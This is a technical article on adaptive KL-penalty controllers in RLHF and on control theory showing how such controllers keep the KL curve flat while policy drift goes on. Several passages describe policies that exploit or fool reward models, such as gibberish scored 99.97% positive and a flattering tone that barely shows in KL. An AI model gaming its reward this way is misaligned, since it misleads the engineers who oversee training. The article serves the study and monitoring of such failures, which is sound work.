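# Adaptive KL controllers in RLHF and the policy drift they can hide

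## What the KL curve measures in RLHF and why engineers watch it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that writes good summaries or helpful answers. Training moves the model away from its starting point. Some of that movement is intended, but a model that moves too far tends to produce rubbish, so engineers track the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model in training and a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL curve plots this divergence against training time.

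### The training loop

The RLHF recipe for language models goes back to a project at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a given style and to summarise text.

They began with human comparisons. GPT-2 wrote four outputs for each prompt, and a paid labeler picked the best. The researchers had tried asking for absolute scores, but people could not give fine-grained ones consistently. In the version that later became standard, which Çağatan and Akgün (2025) restate in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, labelers choose between two outputs.

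The next step was to train the reward model, r, a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score. Training raised the score of the output the labeler had picked relative to the other three. Ziegler and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that the starting model's outputs had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. One point of reward therefore equals one standard deviation of the starting model's scores.

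Reinforcement learning starts at this point. The model being trained is called the policy, written π, and it starts as an exact copy of the reference model, written ρ, which never changes. In each round, the policy generates an output for every prompt in a batch, the reward model scores the outputs, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make outputs with better-than-expected scores more likely. The next round uses a new batch. In the style tasks, a batch held 1,024 outputs and a run used two million, so the policy went through roughly two thousand rounds. PPO limits each round's change only relative to a recent version of the policy, so small changes can still add up to a large difference from ρ.

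### KL divergence and nats

KL divergence puts a number on how far. For a prompt x and outputs y, it is

KL(π, ρ) = the average of log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) over the outputs y that the policy writes.

In practice the training code takes an output the policy has just written, computes its probability under each model, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. Language models assign probabilities one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the log-ratio of a whole output is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Suppose a policy in training for cheerful prose writes "a wonderful day", with these invented probabilities:

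| Token | Probability under π | Probability under ρ | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.22 |
| wonderful | 0.30 | 0.03 | +2.30 |
| day | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| whole phrase | 0.030 | 0.003 | +2.30 |

The policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write this phrase, and one word accounts for the difference. With natural logarithms, the log-ratio is in nats, where one nat is a factor of e, or about 2.72. A single token or output can have a negative log-ratio, as "day" does here, but the true average over the policy's outputs cannot be negative, and it is zero only when the two models assign identical probabilities. The code logs an imperfect estimate of that average from a batch of samples.

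For the positive-sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL of 10 nats. At that KL, a typical output is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. Spread over a 24-token continuation, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token, which is why a policy can have a KL of 10 nats and still write readable English.

KL divergence is not a true distance, as Nathan Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although people in the field often call it "KL distance". Swapping the policy and the reference model generally changes the number. Because the average is over the policy's outputs, KL is largest when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write.

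### The penalised objective

Measuring KL and penalising it are separate choices, and the usual RLHF run does both. Instead of the raw score, PPO maximises

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

The KL coefficient β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of departure from the reference model. At β = 0.1, the phrase in the table loses 0.23 points, so if the reward model gave it 1.5, PPO would use a reward of 1.27. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the second term is exactly β times KL(π, ρ).

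Ziegler and colleagues gave the penalty three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, which discourages the policy from settling on one stock answer. It also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, since that model learned from comparisons of ordinary outputs and its scores for strange ones may be meaningless. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The follow-up paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), kept the first two purposes.

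They also trained a policy without the penalty, using a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward. The policy answered unrelated prompts with the same string of repeated words, including "easily" and "instantly", and the classifier rated this gibberish 99.97% positive. An entropy bonus alone did not replace the anchoring to ρ, because the policy then produced only slightly more varied gibberish.

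Even with a perfect reward model, RLHF would still need something to keep the policy close to the reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text. Even if that text were the best one, a useful language model has to be able to write others.

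Lambert's textbook describes the KL penalty as the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026, but in *Lecture 10* of an accompanying course, Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models and software agents have dropped it. In those recipes, a program often checks the answers, and such a check is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The recipe for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has no KL penalty and no reference model.

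### Where the penalised objective leads

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Take logarithms, solve for r, and substitute the result into the average of R. The objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*.

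The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Lambert calls the result a "reward-tilted reference". Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with ρ as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

A toy case shows how reward and β trade off. Suppose ρ produces only two outputs, equally often, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. At β = 1, the best policy produces the higher-scoring output 2.7 times as often as the other, and its KL from ρ is 0.11 nats. At β = 0.5, the ratio is 7.4 to 1 and the KL is 0.33 nats. At β = 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for summarising news articles, the ratio is 22,000 to 1. The KL is then 0.69 nats, approximately its maximum here of log 2, because the policy almost never produces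 the other output.

Doubling the reward gap while leaving β at 1 produces the same policy as halving β, since the formula contains only the ratio r/β. A stronger reward increases the gain from departing from the reference model, and a smaller β reduces the penalty for doing so.

Training runs usually stop before the policy reaches π*, the optimum given by the formula, so the KL curve tracks a policy that is not yet optimal. In the test with the sentiment classifier, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum. After two million outputs, their policies still earned well below the best reward available at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap.

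### How engineers read the curve

The curve takes almost no extra computation to make, since the code already needs the log-ratios for the penalty. Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used open-source training library TRL, says in its *Training FAQ* that loss is a poor guide to progress in reinforcement learning, and that engineers should look first at mean reward and KL. The KL curve compares the policy with the reference model. TRL also logs a second KL number, which compares consecutive versions of the policy, and Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page warns against confusing the two.

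Mean reward alone is not enough, because it rises whether the policy is getting better at the task or better at fooling the reward model. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists fooling the reward model among the failures in which the loss falls and the reward curve looks healthy throughout. The KL curve adds a measure of how far the policy moved from the reference model to get its reward.

In a fixed-β run, where the KL coefficient never changes, the KL curve is fairly easy to interpret. The penalty per nat is constant, so if KL rises sharply, either the reward is pulling the policy harder or the optimiser has made an abrupt update. Çağatan and Akgün, who trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, report that KL in well-tuned runs grows at first and then increases slowly. Lambert shows a run with β at zero in which KL rises and then fluctuates, and calls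 that healthy too.

Lambert's rule is that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' manual, also treats a slow rise as fine and a sudden spike as a problem. It lists several possible causes of a spike. The learning rate may be so high that one update moves the policy too far, the policy may have found an exploit in the reward model or collapsed onto a single template, or one unlucky batch may have pushed it. The remedy depends on the cause. For instance, engineers can lower the learning rate in the first case and raise β if the policy has found an exploit. They can't identify the cause from the spike alone, but it alerts them to investigate.

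The slow rise can also go on too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. As KL grew, the gold score rose and then fell, even though the smaller model's score kept improving, an effect called over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of KL and a and b are constants of the setup. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so each setup has a KL beyond which further training lowers the gold score. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL and only made the run settle earlier, much as early stopping would have, though this result may depend on the hyperparameters.

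KL is therefore a meaningful gauge of over-optimisation, but it has no universal scale. The *Training FAQ* recommends keeping KL between 0 and 10, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives 3 to 10 as healthy, but these ranges are rules of thumb. KL adds up over tokens, so longer outputs can have a higher total. Çağatan and Akgün found that their 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably on only a small amount of KL, and concluded that the workable amount varies with model size. Gao and colleagues found that generating many outputs and keeping the best-scoring one uses far less KL than reinforcement learning does; picking the best of 60,000 uses about 10 nats. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. An engineer learns more from a change in KL within a run, or from a comparison with earlier runs of the same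 setup, than from the number itself.

Some failures barely show up in the KL curve even with β fixed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with little effect on overall KL. But engineers watch the curve because a large increase in the pull away from the reference model has a good chance of appearing as a bend or a spike.

All of this assumes that β is fixed and KL is free to change. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues instead used an adaptive controller, because variation between seeds made runs hard to compare. The controller raises β when measured KL is above a chosen target and lowers it when KL is below. A larger β is the manual's remedy for an exploited reward model, and the controller applies it automatically whenever KL is high, whatever the cause. The KL curve then stays near its target, which raises the question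 of what an engineer can still learn from it.

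## How the adaptive controller adjusts the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues added their controller so that runs with different seeds could be compared fairly. A policy that has moved further from the reference model usually earns more reward, so a gap in reward between two runs might only reflect how far each policy had moved. The engineer sets a target KL, and the controller adjusts β during training to reach it.

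β is hard to choose in advance anyway. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, remark that it is hard to find one value that works across different problems, or even from start to finish of a single run. A worked case in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why. Suppose an output earns a reward of 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not, and the aim is a policy whose outputs are valid 90% of the time. If the reference model gets 10% of its outputs right, the optimal policy reaches 90% at β = 0.23. If the reference model gets 50% right, the same aim needs β = 0.45, and a β of 0.23 would take it to nearly 99%.

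A KL target only partly solves this problem. By the same formula, the policy with 90% valid outputs has a KL of 1.76 nats from the weaker reference model and 0.37 nats from the stronger one. The same target therefore corresponds to a different amount of improvement when an engineer reuses it with another reference model. But a target does make runs that share a reference model comparable, which solves the problem Ziegler and colleagues had.

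### The update rule

After each batch, the controller compares measured KL with the target and computes a relative error:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 ).

The clip function replaces anything below −0.2 with −0.2 and anything above 0.2 with 0.2. The controller then updates the KL coefficient:

β ← β · (1 + 0.1e).

The constant 0.1 is the gain, which sets how strongly β responds to a given error. The table shows six updates with a target of 6 nats and an initial β of 0.15. The KL values are invented and change much faster than they would in a real run.

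| Measured KL | Relative error | After clipping | β multiplied by | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.20 | 0.98 | 0.1470 |
| 3.0 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.98 | 0.1441 |
| 5.4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.99 | 0.1426 |
| 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.1426 |
| 6.6 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 1.01 | 0.1440 |
| 12.0 | +1.00 | +0.20 | 1.02 | 0.1469 |

Every run begins with KL at zero, as in the first row, so the controller starts by weakening the penalty. It continues to do so at the maximum rate until KL reaches 4.8 nats, which is 80% of the target. Because the controller encourages the policy to move further when KL is below the target, as well as restraining it when KL is above, the target is not simply a ceiling.

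In the last row, KL is double the target and β rises by 2%. It would also rise by 2% if KL were 7.2, or 60. Measured KL is a noisy estimate, and this cap keeps a single unusual batch from changing β much. It also limits how quickly β can respond. At 2% per update, β needs 35 updates to double and 117 to grow tenfold. This hardly matters over a whole style-task run, which lasted about two thousand updates. But if KL jumps within a few updates, β will still be close to its old value when the jump is over.

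Ziegler and colleagues, whose paper brought the adaptive controller to RLHF, used it for only two of their four main tasks. They set a target of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. They also used a target of 8 in a test on a smaller model, with the sentiment classifier in place of human labelers. For the two summarizing tasks, they used a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

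### The released code

OpenAI's published code writes the rule slightly differently:

β ← β · (1 + e · n / horizon),

where n is the number of outputs in the batch and the horizon is a constant. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a close reproduction of the style experiments, lists an initial β of 0.15, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. With the style tasks' batch of 1,024 outputs, n/horizon is 0.1024, which is the paper's gain of 0.1 to within rounding. Hugging Face gives the target of 6 for both style tasks, though the paper has 10 for sentiment, so a setting taken from the code is not necessarily the one behind a published result.

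Dividing by a horizon makes the controller's speed depend on the number of outputs rather than the number of updates. With batches of 512, the gain would be 0.0512 and β would take 68 updates to double instead of the current 34. Doubling takes about 35,000 outputs in both cases.

The horizon form is also easy to misuse. Its argument is named "n_steps" in the code, so a programmer could reasonably take it to mean the number of training steps and pass 1 for each update. With a horizon of 10,000, β could then change by at most 0.002% per update and would need almost 35,000 updates to double. The controller would appear enabled in the configuration file, but β would be effectively fixed.

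### Why KL settles at the target

Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller". The name describes how β changes, since each update moves log β by an amount proportional to the error. Control engineers usually classify a controller by its output, which here is β, so they would call this an integral controller. This classification is derived from the formula, not from an experiment.

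Taking logarithms of the update gives log βₜ₊₁ = log βₜ + log(1 + 0.1eₜ). The clip keeps 0.1e between −0.02 and 0.02, and for numbers that small log(1 + 0.1e) equals 0.1e to within about 1%. Repeating the step from the initial value β₀ gives

log βₜ ≈ log β₀ + 0.1 · (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ₋₁).

The current β thus depends on the sum of all past errors, which in continuous time is called an integral. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, uses the update β ← β · exp(α(KL − target)), where α is the gain. Under this update, log β is exactly its initial value plus α times the sum of past errors, but the paper still describes the rule as proportional control.

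A controller that was proportional in the usual sense could leave the KL permanently above its target. Suppose it set β = 0.15 · (1 + e), with no clipping, in a run that needs β = 0.30 to stay at the target of 6 nats. The formula gives 0.30 only when the error is 1, which means a KL of 12 nats. But at β = 0.30 the KL would be 6, so the error would be zero and the formula would give 0.15 again. The run would therefore settle with β below 0.30 and KL above 6.

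The integral rule has no such gap. β keeps rising as long as KL is above 6 and can stop changing only when the error is zero, so once β has settled, KL must be at the target. This holds whether the required β is 0.30 or 3, and whatever the reason for the difference. The controller is effective for this reason, but the KL curve is also a poor place to look for faults.

The argument depends on a few conditions, the first being that some value of β would bring KL to the target. In the earlier toy case with two equally likely outputs, KL could not exceed 0.69 nats. If the target there were 1 nat, the error would stay at −0.2 after clipping, and β would shrink by 2% per update for as long as training lasted. Neither version of the 2019 rule sets a lower or upper limit on β, so the penalty would be almost gone after a few hundred updates.

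KL also stays slightly off target if the β needed to hold it there keeps changing. In a fixed-β run, KL often rises slowly for a long time. To hold KL steady, the controller has to keep raising β, and it can do so only while KL is above the target. If β has to grow by 0.2% per update, the error must stay at 0.02, so KL stays at 6.12 nats instead of 6. An offset that small would be hard to see on a noisy curve.

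When measured KL fluctuates, the controller brings the average clipped error to zero, give or take a fraction of a percent. If some readings are very high, clipping reduces their effect on the controller, so the plain average of measured KL can end up somewhat above the target.

### Overshoot and PID control

Integral control is known to overshoot. When KL falls back to its target after a period above it, the sum of past errors is still large, so β is still high and pushes KL below the target. The sum starts to shrink only once KL is below the target.

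Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, studied this problem in simulated robots. Their robots earned reward for reaching goals and incurred a cost for touching hazards, and training had to keep the cost under a limit. The standard method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, as training proceeds:

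λ ← max(0, λ + K · (cost − limit)).

λ plays the part of β, and Stooke and colleagues identify this update as integral control. In most of their environments it made the cost overshoot the limit or swing around it, with λ lagging a quarter of a cycle behind. The mathematics is that of a weight on a spring with friction. The integral term acts as the spring, and without enough friction the weight bounces.

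To fix this, they used a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. The proportional term responds to the current error and damps the swings. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit. They kept the integral term because without it, a lasting violation could remain at the end of training. Raising the integral gain alone also removed the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

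How much of this carries over to RLHF is uncertain. Stooke and colleagues controlled a hazard cost, with a one-sided limit, in small networks. Their update also adds to λ, whereas the 2019 rule multiplies β. In their experiments, multiplying the rewards by ten made the controller behave as if its gains were ten times smaller, because λ had to move ten times as far in steps of the same size. A multiplicative rule avoids this problem because a tenfold rise in β takes 117 updates at the maximum rate from any starting value.

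Overshoot seems most likely at the start of a run. If KL takes 50 updates to get near the target, the penalty coefficient β can fall from 0.15 to about 0.055 in that time. Hugging Face saw large early KL spikes when training GPT-2 XL with PyTorch's version of the Adam optimiser. On the sentiment task, with a target of 6 nats, KL reached 17.5 in one seed. Hugging Face attributes the spikes to that optimiser, which made larger early updates than the TensorFlow version OpenAI had used. Whether or not the controller contributed to the spikes, adjusting β by 2% per update was too slow to prevent KL from reaching almost three times the target.

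### PPO's double-or-halve rule and later variants

An older rule is much faster. Schulman and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as one of two ways to keep PPO's updates small. After each policy update, it doubles β if KL is more than 1.5 times the target and halves β if KL is less than two-thirds of the target. Between those limits it leaves β alone, so it doesn't push KL towards the exact target. Ten updates can change β by a factor of about a thousand. Schulman and colleagues chose 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that performance was not very sensitive to them. The initial β hardly mattered either, because the rule quickly corrected it.

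This rule uses the KL between consecutive versions of the policy, not the KL from the reference model. Schulman and colleagues tried tiny targets for it, from 0.003 to 0.03 nats. The two KLs are easy to confuse. Hugging Face describes the 2019 controller as using the KL between the current and previous policy, but Ziegler and colleagues' formula uses the KL from the reference model.

Schulman and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed penalties on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The best adaptive setting averaged 0.74 and the best fixed β averaged 0.72. Clipping the probability ratios, PPO's other way of limiting updates, reached 0.82 and became the standard. The 0.02 difference is weak evidence for the adaptive penalty, although its worst setting (0.68) beat the worst fixed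 one (0.62). All of these runs used the intended rewards, so they didn't test how either penalty performs with a corrupted objective.

*KLip-PPO* (2026) describes the adjustment of β in this rule as a dual gradient step, similar to a Lagrange multiplier update. β weights the penalty for exceeding a limit on KL, and it rises while KL is above that limit. The thresholds and multipliers vary a good deal. RLlib, a general reinforcement-learning library, has used a version that multiplies β by 1.5 when KL is more than twice the target and halves it when KL is less than half the target. One increase followed by one decrease leaves β at 75% of its starting value, so this version loosens the penalty faster than it tightens it.

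Several papers from 2026 put limits on β. *Beyond Importance Sampling* keeps the double-or-halve rule and restricts β to a wide range. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, which trains Llama 3.2 models on scientific argumentation, uses smaller steps and a much narrower range. *Pixelis*, which trains a model to reason about images, uses a PID rule.

| Rule | KL target | Change in β per update | Limits on β |
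|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | 0.003 to 0.03 | doubled or halved when KL is off by a factor of 1.5 | none |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 6 to 10 | at most 2% | none |
| *Beyond Importance Sampling* | 0.02 | doubled or halved when KL is off by a factor of 1.5 | 0.01 to 5 |
| *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* | 0.03 | multiplied or divided by 1.5 when KL is off by more than 20% | 0.02 to 0.15 |
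| *Pixelis* | 0.15 per token | set by the PID formula | 0.001 to 100 |

The controller can adjust β only between a floor and a ceiling. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, β can go from its floor to its ceiling in five steps. If KL is still too high at that point, the controller can't raise the penalty any further, so the rest of the run behaves like one with β fixed at 0.15, and KL can rise again. The range in *Pixelis* spans a factor of 100,000, so its controller can change the penalty far more to hold KL in place.

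The *Pixelis* rule multiplies β by 1 plus the sum of a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. These labels are misleading in the same way as "proportional" was in 2019. Because the multiplications accumulate, the "proportional" term acts as integral control on log β, and the "derivative" term acts as proportional control, which damps oscillation. *Pixelis* reports that this rule settles faster and overshoots less than the simpler update when the data change.

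### Adaptive, static and absent penalties today

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) adopted the 2019 rule for RL4LMs, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning. The paper reports that its experiments generally used a gain of 0.2, but the RL4LMs code hard-codes 0.1. β can double in 18 updates with a gain of 0.2 and in 35 with a gain of 0.1.

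Lambert reports that practitioners have since gone back to a small static β, and that many recipes for reasoning models use no KL penalty at all. TRL still included the adaptive controller in version 0.11.4, but its developers deleted it when they rewrote the library. Open-instruct, another open-source codebase, uses a static β of 0.05.

Developers of tool-using agents have taken the trend further. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and Kimi K3 also does without one. Lambert and colleagues tested the penalty for TMax, their recipe for command-line agents. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. They were mainly worried that, in long tasks, the copy of the policy that generates the outputs drifts from the copy in training. A penalty for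 moving away from the starting model does not address that. In TMax, the instabilities were absent below five turns and grew worse beyond ten.

The controller remains available in several libraries, usually switched off. In verl, a widely used training library, an engineer has to change two settings to use it. verl's *Config Explanation* shows that the KL penalty in the reward is off by default, and that its coefficient is fixed unless the engineer selects the adaptive type. The adaptive type defaults to a horizon of 10,000, as in OpenAI's code, and a target of 0.1. The page does not give the target's unit, so an engineer who turns the controller on without checking could get either a very strict target or a fairly ordinary one. A target of 0.1 nats for a whole output would be sixty times stricter than OpenAI's 6, while 0.1 nats per token would add up to 2.4 nats over the 24 tokens of a 2019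 style continuation.

OpenRLHF adjusts the coefficient only if the user sets a KL target. Otherwise, the coefficient stays at its initial value, which is 0.01 by default, as OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* explains. The guide's standard recipe for a mathematics model sets no target and uses a coefficient of 0.00001, which is close to no penalty. Version 0.10.2 renamed all the command-line options and deleted several dead ones, but *Common CLI Options* still lists the KL target and horizon.

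OpenDILab's LightRFT and PyTorch's TorchRL each offer an adaptive and a fixed controller. LightRFT's *lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* and TorchRL's *AdaptiveKLController* both cite Ziegler and colleagues, and neither has a default target, so the user has to pick one. In other libraries, the user sets the coefficient directly. Swift's default for PPO is 0.05, and AgentFly, a library for training agents, gives 0.0 to 0.001 as common values.

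Recent papers sometimes use "adaptive KL" for methods that adjust β without a KL target. *expo* (2026) scales β according to the model's accuracy on the current batch. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts its coefficient according to the sign of the average reward, and notes that the standard adaptive controller instead steers towards a KL value. Neither design holds KL at a chosen value, so KL can still respond to a change in the reward.

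Researchers still use KL targets when they need to compare runs, much as they did in 2019. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that the same β gave different KL values in models of different sizes, so its PID controller targets a KL of 0.15 in every run. Cundy and Gleave, in earlier work on the same question, used a default β of 0.1. In one setting with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the controller's median β was 0.13, close to that default, but β ranged from 0.05 to 7.76 over the run, a factor of about 155. The 2026 paper's main findings also held with a fixed β.

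## Why a controlled variable stops reporting disturbances

An adaptive controller holds KL much as cruise control holds a car's speed on hills. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, simulate a 1,600 kg car travelling at 20 metres per second as it reaches a 4° slope. The speed drops by less than 1 metre per second and recovers after 20 seconds, while the throttle goes from 0.17 to almost fully open. By the equations of their model, the car then needs a throttle of about 0.69 to keep its speed until the hill ends, four times the setting for a flat road. Someone who watched only the speedometer would see a small dip and then a steady 20, and would have to check the throttle to know that the car was still climbing.

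Control engineers call the speed the controlled variable and the throttle setting the control action. The hill is a disturbance, meaning anything other than the control action that affects the controlled variable. Controlled measurements in factories hide disturbances just as the speedometer does, and the statisticians who look for faults in factories have worked out the algebra.

### A fault in a controlled process

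Tsung (2001), in *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes*, uses a very simple model:

error = control action + disturbance,

where the error is the output's distance from its target. An integral controller moves the action against the error at every step:

new action = old action − k · error.

Suppose a machine fills packets, k is 0.5, and a worn valve starts adding 4 grams to every packet.

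| Packet | Disturbance (g) | Control action (g) | Error (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | +4 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | +4 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | +4 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | +4 | −3.75 | 0.25 |
| 6 | +4 | −3.875 | 0.125 |

The error halves with each packet and the control action approaches −4. For a fault of size δ, the error on packet t is δ(1 − k)ᵗ⁻¹. Like β, the action can settle only when the error is zero, so if the process is stable, the action settles at −δ whatever the value of k. A proportional term would change the path to that value but not the value itself. By the tenth packet the error is less than a hundredth of a gram, so an inspector who weighs packets will find nothing wrong, although the valve is as worn as before.

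A fault that keeps getting worse does cause a small, lasting error in the output. If the valve's overfill grows by 0.1 grams with each packet, the control action has to fall by 0.1 grams each time, which it does only if the packets stay 0.2 grams too heavy. Meanwhile, the control action keeps moving away from its starting point.

Tsung warns that this kind of compensation can mask defects and drifts until the process fails catastrophically. This can happen when the control action reaches its limit. On a 6° hill, the throttle in Murray and Åström's model reaches its limit while the controller is correcting the loss of speed. By their equations, the car can still hold 20 metres per second there at about 94% of full throttle. On a 7° hill, the car would keep slowing down even at full throttle in the same gear.

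### The window of opportunity

In the packet example, an alarm set at 3 grams would sound for the first packet only. With a slower controller, where k is 0.1, it would sound for the first three. Process engineers call the short period in which the output still shows a fault the "window of opportunity". Better control shortens this window, so an engineer has less time to spot a fault in the output.

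Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992), in *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, faced this trade-off at a General Electric polymer plant. Their controller adjusted the amount of catalyst to keep each batch's viscosity on target. They left out integral action, partly so that they could find and remove lasting faults. Without it, the controller cancelled only about three-quarters of a lasting shift, and the other quarter stayed in the viscosity measurements. They watched for it with a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations until the total is too large to be chance. The chart led the plant's staff to a faulty catalyst feed valve and to reactors that could not exchange heat fast enough. The 2019 KL controller has only the integral part, so once it has cancelled a lasting shift, the average KL error contains no remaining deviation for such a chart to add up.

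### Monitoring the control action

J. F. MacGregor, whom Vander Wiel and colleagues quote, compared automatic control strategies to "bandaids that hide things that should be improved at the process level". In 1991 he suggested monitoring the control action, since a fault should make it larger than usual. Several other researchers took up the idea.

Tsung gives another reason to expect it to work. For a controller that minimises mean squared error and a common class of wandering disturbances, the variance of the disturbance equals the variance of the output plus the variance of the control action, so any variation the controller removes from the output appears in the action.

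Tsung then compared the two kinds of monitoring in simulations. The disturbance followed the rule

dₜ = φ dₜ₋₁ + aₜ − θ aₜ₋₁,

where aₜ is a random shock and the constants φ and θ set how much of the past carries over. At time zero, the mean of the disturbance jumped by two standard deviations. One chart tracked the output and another the control action, each with limits that gave one false alarm in about 370 readings. The last two columns are averages over 10,000 runs. The share of the jump that the controller leaves in the output follows from Tsung's equations and is (1 − φ)/(1 − θ).

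| φ | θ | Share of the jump left in the output | Readings until alarm: control action | Readings until alarm: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | 7.6 | 40.9 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 13% | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | 360% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.8 | −0.5 | 120% | 56.2 | 2.9 |

The output chart detected the jump faster in three of the four processes, but this is weaker evidence against MacGregor's suggestion than it looks. In the last two processes, the controller made the jump larger instead of cancelling it, so the jump showed in the output. The first two are closer to integral control, and the output chart was faster in one of them.

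The average of 4.6 in the second row is also less reassuring than it looks. The jump there is 4.8 times the output's normal standard deviation and the alarm limit is 3, so the chart catches the fault on the first reading about 96% of the time. To bring the average up to 4.6, the remaining runs must have averaged roughly a hundred readings. In the run that Tsung plotted, the output chart missed the first reading and had still raised no alarm after 50, while the control-action chart raised one at the 16th.

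No single chart is best for every process, and engineers rarely know a process well enough to choose in advance. Tsung therefore recommends monitoring both variables. Two charts produce up to twice as many false alarms, so the engineer has to widen the limits, in this case from 3 to about 3.2 standard deviations. Hotelling's T² instead combines both readings into a single distance from normal, allowing for their usual correlation. It can do better when that correlation is strong, but it requires a good estimate of the correlation. Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2020), in *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control*, point out that separate charts may make it easier to understand how the disturbance and the controller each affect the process.

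Vander Wiel and colleagues object that if the control rule is known, the output and the control action contain exactly the same information, so monitoring one is enough, and they monitored the output. Their argument also applies to the KL controller, because anyone with the initial β and every measured KL value could recompute β at each update. But a lasting change in the reward may shift each KL reading by less than the noise, and β accumulates those shifts. Tsung notes that the action of an integral controller is proportional to the sum that a CUSUM chart tracks. The log β curve is therefore close to a CUSUM chart of the clipped KL error, and every adaptive run produces this curve without extra work.

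### Causes without correlations

Worthwhile Canadian Initiative, an economics blog quoted in Washington Monthly, describes a driver trying to keep a constant speed on a hilly road. The passenger does not know that the gas pedal speeds a car up or that hills slow it down. If the driver succeeds, the passenger sees the pedal and the road go up and down while the speed stays the same, and could easily conclude that neither affects the speed.

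Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, quantified this effect by simulating an integral controller with the same equation as the packet machine, error = control action + disturbance. The disturbance varied randomly on a timescale of about a second, and the controller took about a hundredth of a second to cancel a change.

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
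|---|---|---|
| Control action and controlled variable | yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | yes | 0.043 |
| Control action and disturbance | no | −0.999 |

In these runs, Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, so the variables with a direct causal link look unrelated. The disturbance and the control action are almost perfectly correlated, even though the controller never measures the disturbance. The pattern persists in longer runs and under different settings because the controller is designed to stop the disturbance from affecting the controlled variable.

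Measuring most of the disturbance does not help much either. With complete measurements, the sum of the control action and the disturbance correlates perfectly with the controlled variable. When Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, that correlation fell from 1 to 0.13, because the unmeasured part varied much more than the controlled variable did.

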